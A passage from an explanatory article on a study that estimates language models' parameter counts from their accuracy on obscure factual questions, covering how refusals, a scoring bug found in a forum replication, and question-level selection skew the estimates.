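N = 10^((A − β) / 0.159)

where A is a model's accuracy as a fraction, N its size in billions of parameters and β the line's starting value.

Nobody tuned the prompt to the answers, so it can't have supplied them, but it can fail to bring them out, as LAMA's handwritten templates did. The most visible cause is now refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. At the fifth level of difficulty, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Li scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and the questions about computer scientists invite the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. By the formula, the 21.5-point gap makes the newer model look about 22 times smaller. Li therefore calls the estimates for such models lower bounds.

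The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two members of the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the code and got about 1.5 trillion. They found two faults in the study. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key, for instance because several researchers share a name. Wrong answers were also supposed to cost points, but the program raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and made the fitted line too flat, so a high score corresponded to an enormous size.

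Li conceded both points and said he had chosen the scoring rule for its fit to the open models. When he recalculated, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion depending on the rule and the models used for the fit. Choosing a scoring rule by its results is also a kind of search, and here it changed the estimate more than fivefold while every model's output stayed the same. The revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 questions and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

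Sorting the questions into levels also introduces a selection effect. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models got them right, and the sixth level consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly. This guaranteed the model's score of about 90% on that level, so Li leaves the Gemini family out of the size estimates.

One of Li's results held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. Among open models of the same size, newer ones answer no more of these questions than older ones, although they do much better on tests of reasoning. Taken at face value, this means developers have not found a way to store more obscure facts in the same number of parameters. But the test measures a model's reply to one prompt. If newer open models decline to answer more often, as some of the closed ones do, they could store more facts than older models and still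 show no improvement.
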